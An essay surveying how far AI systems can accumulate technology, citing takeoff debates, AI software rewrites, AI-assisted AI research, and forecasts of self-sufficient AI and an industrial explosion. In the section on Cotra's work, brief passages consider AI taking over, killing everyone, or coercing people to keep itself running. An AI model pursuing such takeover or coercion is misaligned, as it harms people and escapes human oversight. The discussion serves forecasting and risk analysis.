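If AI systems do accumulate technology well, they might add it to the stock people use, as human inventors do, or build a separate stock of their own. Only a separate stock would put people in the position of gorillas, who get no benefit from human inventions.

Grace expects AI that is moderately better than people to add to humanity's shared stock of technology. A household today has no reason to develop its own private technology, because it does far better by selling its labour and buying what others make. An AI would be in a similar position, except that its owners would probably keep the wages. An online commenter who thinks Henrich's account is roughly right adds that humans built a civilisation apart from other animals because those animals had nothing worth joining. The leap from accumulating no knowledge to accumulating some happens only once.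 An AI that accumulates knowledge slightly faster than people would become one more contributor to the human economy, though a brilliant one that anyone could copy.

Yudkowsky reads the same history very differently. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10% of their impact. He infers that a small change in design can open up a vast range of new abilities, because brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. He adds that once engineers had a working artificial brain, they could make one a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, which evolution could not do. He expects economic growth to continue at about its usual rate until an AI builds its own technology without waiting for anyone's approval.

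Paul Christiano, his opponent in the debate, thinks chimpanzees are a poor guide. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their usefulness could jump when something else changed. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so they should get most of the benefit of each improvement as it happens. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over a four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles within a single year. He also argues that AI will take over the work of improving AI when it does this about as fast as people do, because if it were much faster, it would already have taken over.

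Yudkowsky's best reply is that, because of feedback, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it. A nuclear reactor has similar feedback, since each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999, the reaction dies away, and if they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, the first reactor has about 1/22,000 of the neutrons it started with, and the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with.

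Both sides can agree that such thresholds exist, since Henrich's model has one too. They disagree about whether AI would cross a new threshold or only the one humans crossed long ago. The record so far favours Christiano on timing. Tao and colleagues mention a 2024 system that improved its own supporting code, so programs that are mediocre at self-improvement have existed for about two years, not a month. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these programs leave the underlying model unchanged and so haven't completed the cycle of self-improvement he has in mind.

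The skills that AI agents write today are also shared with people. They are mostly plain text and short programs that people can read, sell and pass on to other models. This is partly because the companies that run the agents want the skills to be shared, and it could change if agents kept their best methods secret.

### Machine culture

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, including Henrich, use "machine culture" to mean culture that machines generate or pass on. They argue that intelligent machines are changing all three parts of cultural evolution: machines produce new ideas, chatbots pass knowledge on, and recommendation systems affect which ideas people choose.

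Their main example of a new idea is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at one in 10,000. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, yet it rediscovered strategies that people had developed over centuries and then went beyond them. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that machines need a culture to inherit. However, AlphaGo Zero could play as many games against itself as it needed, which gave it something like a society's worth of experience. Grace could therefore accept it as a society-sized entity whose world was limited to Go.

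People then learned from the machines. Professional players' decisions had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, but they improved suddenly after AlphaGo's victory. Some of the players' new moves differed from both older human play and AlphaGo's own moves, so they were building on what they had learned instead of just copying it.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this process with 1,155 people. Participants chose ten moves through a network to collect points. People tend to avoid early losses, but the best strategy was to accept them to reach links worth 400 points each. The experiment had 30 populations of five generations each, and everyone after the first generation could choose a member of the previous generation to learn from. In half of the populations, three of the eight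 players in the first generation were machines that had trained on 1,000 networks.

In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the best strategy. In the other 15 populations, people learned it from the machines. Nine of these were still using it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, while the other six had lost it. An earlier experiment by the same group was less successful, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, because people copied a better solution from an AI but later learners did not take it up.

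The new experiment worked because the strategy was hard to find but easy to learn, and visibly better. In pilot tests, Brinkmann and colleagues found that people could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves. Similarly, biologists use the protein shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, but they have not learned to predict them themselves.

AlphaFold suggests a possibility between one shared stock of technology and two separate ones. People might own and use what AI systems invent without understanding it. They would be better off than gorillas because they would still benefit from the inventions, but they would depend on machines to repair and improve them. *Concept 3*, another statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, predicts that future competition will be between mixed groups of humans and machines. In that case, the technological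 advantage might not separate humans from machines.

Some social scientists reject the idea of AI as a rival even more firmly. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises the view of Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans that large models are a cultural technology, closer to a printing press or a market than to an intelligent agent. They say these models reorganise what people have already written and lose some of it in the process. This is a good description of a model that summarises documents, but a poor one of AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to reorganise, or of agents that develop better skills through practice.

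### How much better could tools get?

Even an AI that could build on everything people know would gain little if existing tools were already nearly as good as tools can be. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom", and thinks it varies greatly between tasks. Nobody can beat a careful human at noughts and crosses. She suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could barely improve them. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can.

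Headroom is larger where people use very inefficient methods. Before calculators, one could have guessed that machines would be much faster at arithmetic, because people can keep only a few digits in mind. Bensinger makes the same point about working memory, and it might apply to much of science. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall. But she also describes a possible future with only a brief golden age of science, in which progress is extremely fast where thinking was the main obstacle but not in fields like medicine.

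Soares thinks there is enormous room to surpass human abilities. He replied to Grace that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers exist", meaning powers that people lack only because they don't understand enough. Ribosomes build proteins in living cells from genetic instructions. They already work and are everywhere, so an AI that understood proteins well enough might be able to design molecular machines and have ordinary laboratories make the first parts.

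Ribosomes prove that much better small machines than ours are possible, which supports Bensinger on how far technology could go. But they don't prove that an AI could design such machines quickly or by thought alone. Evolution found ribosomes through an immense amount of trial and error, and an AI might also need many experiments before a design worked outside a computer.

The room for improvement that matters most for dominance may be in contests. A slightly better chess player wins most games, whereas a slightly better fork is worth very little. Grace points out that such gains don't last if both sides can keep investing, because new defences soon follow new methods of attack. People could keep up only if they could understand or buy the AI's inventions, or invent something as good themselves.

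## What can AI systems design and build today?

AI systems have got furthest with software, including the software behind AI itself. Their record with proteins, materials and machines is more mixed.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version by hand in the programming language Zig. Programmers using Zig must release memory themselves, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing because its programmers forgot to release some memory or released it twice. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run.

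Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 instead, and it took 11 days:

1. Sumner talked to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. Claude also worked out how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. Other copies of Claude checked both documents, and Sumner read them.
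2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their fastest. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
4. None of the code worked at first. Claude fixed the errors that stopped it from running, and then the failures in Bun's existing tests, until every test passed.
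5. Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the new version.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. About two minutes into the first full run, copies of Claude that shared files began to undo each other's work, so he had Claude change the instructions. When the code was wrong, he usually changed the process that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

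The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a safety check that, in the Zig version, also added a file to a list. The Rust translation looked almost identical, but Rust leaves checks of that kind out of finished programs, so the file never reached the list. But the new version also fixed 128 old bugs, and building the same project 2,000 times in a row now takes 609 megabytes of memory instead of 6,745.

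Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral judge of Claude. But the new Bun is a finished product. *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) dates its release to August 2026.

### Copilot, and why rewrites are easier

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in a similar way. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports an estimate by the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub that the work took around $120,000 in AI usage and three weeks of his own time, spread over three and a half months. It produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub's team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way. He thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

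GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates of the engineer, Toub, reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. But no human read all 800,000 lines of code.

Engineer's Codex explains that agents are very good at rewriting programs because the old program serves as a detailed specification. A computer can check whether the new program behaves the same way, though agents still tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product is harder to build because no test can determine in advance how an interface should feel or whether customers need a certain feature.

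How well AI systems build software seems to depend mostly on having good tests. In Chacon's *Grit*, agents rewrote Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, and the new version passes all of Git's own tests. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Luu thinks almost all AI rewrites are poor, but makes an exception for pgrust, a rewrite of the Postgres database. Its developer tested it so thoroughly that he found several bugs in Postgres itself.

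These projects are better evidence that AI can build than that it can invent, because people had already decided what Bun, Git and Postgres should do. The best evidence of invention comes from mathematics and cryptography. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades and found new ways to attack encryption, without an existing solution to translate. They have also become much better at finding and exploiting computer security weaknesses.

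Agents did less well on a more ordinary mix of programming tasks. From May 2025, Microsoft let its coding agent propose changes to .NET, a large and widely used collection of software for developers. The agent made 878 proposals, each requested by a person, and 67.9% succeeded, compared with 87.1% of proposals from Microsoft's staff. Models have improved a lot since the experiment began, so the gap may well be smaller now.

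### More code, but not many more products

Sumner and Toub are exceptionally skilled, and both had generous budgets. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, since most developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. This is how much output rose among people who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

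| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and his colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose that AI's output X and human effort H matter equally at some stage. With this elasticity, the stage produces

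Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, tripling X raises Y by 24%, and even an infinite X would raise it by only 26%. Writing code even faster would then add little software, and getting much more would require making the human part faster or handing it to machines.

Sumner did the second of these. Copies of Claude reviewed the code and an existing set of tests checked the result, so he never had to read a million new lines. The estimate of 0.25 therefore reflects how most developers worked between 2022 and 2026, and it could rise quickly if more of them trusted machines to check the code.

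People also have to want the software. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, and little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The new apps may be bad, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves. Dix suspects most of the extra code is in side projects and internal tools, which would make app marketplaces a poor place to look for it.

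### AI that helps to build AI

AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI for programming. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This figure doesn't show who decided what to write, and it includes trivial changes as well as important ones.

Anthropic's second measure covers research as well as programming. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see how much of AI development is done by AI. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind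 of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

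The rise since February is striking, but the exact figure deserves some caution because Claude was rating itself, using records from a company that sells it. The index also doesn't show whether the tasks Claude leads are the most important ones. Choosing which idea to test with a month's supply of computing power, for example, might matter more than hundreds of routine tasks.

A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain this, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential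 RSI in 2027*, gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

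If both sets of figures are about right, Claude's help must matter well beyond the tasks it leads. If those tasks had taken up 26% of research time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Most of a doubling would have to come from elsewhere, such as the far larger share of work in which Claude assists a person. This comparison is rough because share of tasks is not the same as share of time.

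The speedup could compound in the way Yudkowsky and Christiano debated, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But people at the company are still using the AI and choosing the direction of the work.

### Proteins, genomes, materials and chips

AI systems design physical things very quickly, but far fewer designs pass testing than are produced, and the share that passes varies greatly from one problem to another.

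Protein design is the strongest example. Pacesa and colleagues, in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), used AI to design proteins that stick to a chosen target, which is how many drugs work. Between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested in the laboratory worked, depending on the target. Researchers used to screen thousands of candidates or more to find a few that worked, and now they can test just a handful. Sticking to a target in a dish is still only an early step towards a medicine.

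Whole genomes are harder to design because many genes have to work together. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers built and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 of them (about 6%) produced working viruses. That success rate is low, and these genomes are among the simplest in nature, but nobody had designed a working genome with AI before. People chose a natural virus as the template, selected the candidates and did the laboratory work.

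Some laboratories also let AI choose the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a system in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, read the results and planned the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. People had built the laboratory and chosen the aim, and they still prepared and loaded the chemicals.

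An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets X-ray measurements of the products, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) reexamined the same measurements and concluded that none of the 41 was a new material. In most cases the software had misidentified the product, and the rest were already known. The robots had worked well enough, but a person with the right expertise could check the products better than the software could at the time.

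Chip design resembles software development because engineers describe circuits in code and can test them in simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by proposing and testing many variations, found unnecessary parts in a circuit for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Google said in 2025 that it had put the change into a forthcoming chip. AlphaEvolve also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Google could use the faster calculation almost immediately, but it couldn't use the new circuit until a factory had made the chip.

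### Robots

Robots have the same trouble with construction, but more obviously. Factories have used industrial robots for decades, but mostly for fixed movements that engineers program in advance. The newer question is whether AI can control robots in work that varies.

Figure, an American robotics company, reported in November 2025 on 11 months of work by its humanoid robots at a BMW car factory in South Carolina. The robots picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for other machines to weld. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. This was real production work, but it was one task in a building that people had arranged for it. The robots' forearms failed more often than any other part, and Figure's engineers had to redesign them.

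Other robots can do a wider range of tasks. *π\*0.6*, published in 2025 by Physical Intelligence, another American company, describes a model that learns partly from its own attempts. Robots running this model made espresso for most of a day, folded laundry in unfamiliar homes and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. Practice more than doubled their speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

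Maintenance has received less attention than assembly. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that could change its own battery. That helps a robot work through the night, but it is a simple task because batteries are designed to be removed. Finding out why a forearm keeps failing and building a better one takes the skills of Figure's engineers, as well as spare parts and a workshop. Whether machines could ever do all of this without people depends on mines, power plants and supply chains as much as on robots.

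On the Bun project, Sumner could start 64 copies of Claude as soon as he had the computers, but somebody has to manufacture 64 robots. Bun's tests make more than a million separate checks each time they run, while a robot learns one attempt at a time, or in a simulation that leaves out some of what happens in a real factory. A robot's mistakes can also cause physical damage, such as a broken windscreen, whereas Sumner lost a few minutes when copies of Claude undid each other's work.

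### What people still do

AI now designs and builds software, and each of the two large rewrites cost about one engineer's annual salary. It can design proteins and simple genomes faster than laboratories can test them. It has made the least progress with machines. It can operate some equipment that people have designed, built and installed, but no one has shown that it can make or repair much of that equipment.

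People set the goal in every one of these projects, even where the AI chose the intermediate steps, and they supplied the materials for all the physical ones. This is partly because of AI systems' limited abilities and partly because people have little reason to let an AI system running a laboratory choose its own goals.

Machines are taking over checking faster than any other human job. The companies behind Bun and Copilot both released new code that nobody had read in full. According to IT之家, automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work for review each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

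## Could AI systems run factories, mines and power plants without people?

People still supply the materials and do most of the repairs when an AI system builds something physical. As long as they do, they could in principle stop AI by refusing to work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed a test for when this dependence would end.

### If everybody died

In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asked what would happen to AI systems if every human suddenly died. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. The population includes its chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that run those industries. To stay powered, it would have to repair power lines and replace worn-out parts. To keep growing, it would also have to mine, manufacture and build, and find new materials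 and sources of energy as the old ones ran out.

Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI, which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". People have argued about whether Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. Cotra thinks it didn't, since it couldn't run a profitable vending machine. But she doesn't find the argument very interesting, because people interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" so differently. A world of machines that keeps running without people is easier to picture. This milestone is also closely connected to the danger that worries her, since AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient would destroy themselves too.

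Whether AI passes the test depends on both what it can do and what machinery people have installed. An AI might know how to run a power station but have no robots to do it with. Cotra counts this as an advantage of the test, because she expects the companies that make chips and AI to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

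Dominance doesn't strictly require self-sufficiency. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take over the world and keep control while people still did some of the physical work, as human rulers have always relied on other people's labour.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Later in 2026, Planned Obsolescence added some intermediate milestones. Cotra asks how much an industry's output would fall if all its human workers disappeared. In every major industry, the answer has always been 100%. Modern farms have tractors and combine harvesters, but without people these would just stand in the fields. She names three points at which this would change:

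- Adequacy: machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left. This has already happened in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a good program.

Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks today's agents would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they had to do all AI research by themselves. The production milestones would come later, once AI systems had learned the physical skills and companies had built enough robots for them to operate.

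Adequacy in production is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If machines could make 1,000 chips a year without people while 5,000 wore out, their production would be adequate, but they would eventually run out of working chips.

### The people behind a chip

A computer chip shows how much human work AI depends on now. Miners dig up quartz, and companies refine it into very pure silicon and slice it into wafers. A chip factory, or "fab", then prints circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, which have a long supply chain of their own.

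The chip factory is probably the most automated part of this chain. Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has between 2,000 and 5,000 machines in each plant. The company has relied on AI for years to manage them because coordinating them is too complicated for people. During the pandemic, only the equipment engineers had to be in the building, but TSMC still advertises for engineers to maintain the machines, diagnose faults and fix them.

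Much of what these engineers know comes from experience with particular machines. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an account by someone who worked in a fab, gives the example of a wrong threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. This usually points to one stage of the process and perhaps one or two machines. Engineers then search the machines' signals and repair history for the cause. An AI could read those records too, but it would probably miss anything the last person to fix the machine didn't write down.

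Finished chips go to other plants for packaging and testing. Won Lee of Amkor, which does this work, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry* that a factory with nobody on the production floor may still need people to oversee the control systems and maintain the equipment. Builders and electricians then have to construct a data centre for the chips and connect it to a power supply. Machines do much of the routine work along this chain, but people do most of the repairs and construction.

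### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, expects AI to depend on people for much longer than Cotra does. The two compared their forecasts in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview that Asterisk magazine published in 2026. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

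Lee's main reason is that physical technology nearly always takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had gone to see Starship's delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels that bring people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread.

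Lee thinks humanoid robots have worse problems. Their hands lack a human hand's sense of touch, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because of a worn elbow motor isn't worth buying. Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger obstacle than their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful quite quickly.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten know-how. Lee thinks that if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also relearn it by trial and error. Lee's example is more convincing about a sudden loss than about gradual automation, in which AI could learn from the engineers for years.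 But AI would probably have to do repairs itself to learn them properly, so it would still need good robot hands.

I find Lee's argument about the last few tasks the hardest to answer.

He expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person nearby to carry parts or repair the robot, because this is cheaper than using a humanoid that can do everything. A company that has automated 99% of a job has already saved most of the wages, so it has little reason to pay to automate the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill the gaps, much as language models learned to write code, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time.

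The number of people that AI needs could become small long before it reached zero. Cotra asks about a society of millions of robots that needs only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can direct them. Lee agrees that AI might direct human workers like this a decade or more before it could do without them, but thinks it would need far more than a thousand because the jobs are too spread out. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit enough people to keep itself running.

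Both of them would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, and how good they are. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and that output was doubling every six months. However, most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. As of July 2026, Tesla had not disclosed how many Optimus robots its new production line had made, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk said that "there is no existing supply chain" for them.

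### An industrial explosion

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, their numbers could grow very quickly. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note. They expect it to start after AI has automated most intellectual work, and to happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, using cameras and sensors to give each of them advice and to coordinate whole factories.
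2. Robots replace the workers. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as all the factories together can make everything they need.
3. Very small machines build things from the molecular scale upwards. This is nanotechnology.

Davidson and Hadshar think the first stage could increase physical output about tenfold. They estimate that the best workers produce up to twice as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to 10.

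This estimate is probably too high. The best firms may be productive partly because they employ the best workers, so the calculation may count the same advantage twice. The factor of three also looks too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, by Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses official US data in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output than average from the same inputs. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 halves the total gain to about sixfold. Binder also thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap between plants.

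For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long robots would take to double in number, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

The first estimate compares factories' output with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $1 of value for every $2 of buildings and equipment they used, so they would need about two years to produce as much equipment as they already had. Factories that ran day and night under better management might do it in a year or less.

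The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would earn $240,000 a year, so it would cover a price of $100,000 in five months. But the robots would also need new factories, and building these quickly is expensive. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would also make the robots cheaper to design and manage. They have less confidence in this method, and elsewhere in the note they say "a few years".

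Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the number of robots. If a million robots double in number every year, there will be just over a billion after ten years. If they double every two years, there will be 32 million. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at that pace a million would become about 3.2 million.

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubles after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots takes a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate.

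### Binder's calculation

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, asks the same question about the whole economy. He assumes that AI can do all human work but invents nothing. He uses US government tables from 2017 of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry has.

A single imaginary industry shows how the calculation works. Suppose that for every dollar of yearly output it uses up a dollars of materials and energy, spends d dollars on replacing worn-out equipment and needs b dollars of equipment. If it reinvests everything that is left, it grows at a yearly rate of

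g = (1 − a − d) / b

With a = 0.5, d = 0.1 and b = 0.7, g is about 0.57, and output doubles in ln 2 / g, or 1.2 years. The full calculation replaces the three numbers with tables A, D and B, and x with a list of every industry's output:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The solution gives the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together and the mix of industries that achieves it. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out this method.

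Binder then adds the costs that the simplest version leaves out. These are the doubling times implied by the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, where each row includes the costs in the rows above it:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
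| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Robots hardly affect the result because they are cheap compared with what they produce. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. The economy doesn't grow this fast today because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and would have nobody to work in extra factories.

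Reaching this speed would take time, because machinery makes up about 1% of US output and would have to make up about 17%. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2*, Binder estimates that energy production would first double in four or five years, then double again in roughly half that time. The starting investment matters little. In a simplified version of the model, investing 13% of national income in automated industry doubles the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% doubles it in about twelve.

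The calculation is a good answer to the claim that factories can't physically reproduce themselves quickly. But it assumes full automation from the start, which Lee doubts. An online forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder similarly objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood".

### Energy and minerals

If a billion robots each used a kilowatt, they would need more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates today, and the factories and mines would need much more. Binder finds that energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. Oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold. Switching to solar or nuclear power at today's costs would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years, but growth would continue.

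technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that physics rules out explosive growth, because more efficient machines lead people to use more energy overall. There is certainly a limit somewhere. DSHR's Blog (2026) describes one that applies even with unlimited fuel, because all the energy we use ends up as heat that the Earth must radiate into space. But humanity's energy use would have to grow about a hundredfold before this heat matched the extra warming from today's greenhouse gases. That leaves room for six or seven doublings, and more with solar power, which mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

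Minerals seem less of a problem. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is harder to supply because miners have already used up many of the best deposits. In an economy ten times larger, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper, close to the point where the metal stops forming separate grains and extraction could take hundreds of times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost slow growth only a little.

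### Factories, gearboxes and chips

The supply of individual parts is a more serious difficulty. The writer Benjamin Todd points out in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that the world makes about 90 million cars a year, which together weigh 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could produce half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they would make over 800 million a year. But Denain and Rivière count components, and find that the world makes enough precision gearboxes for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

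Gearbox makers can expand. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more in the West.

Chip production is harder to expand quickly. SemiWiki reports that, according to TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. If the total is four years and capacity has to double every year, the fabs under construction at any time must have 15 times the capacity of those already running. *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that TSMC is building at about five times its usual pace and still can't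 meet demand.

One reader raised this problem in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so it could afford to build many more fabs in advance. That answers the worry about cost, but it doesn't show that the industry could find enough lithography machines or people who know how to use them. Binder accepts that his model might miss a bottleneck within a larger industry.

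### Laws, and the jobs that remain

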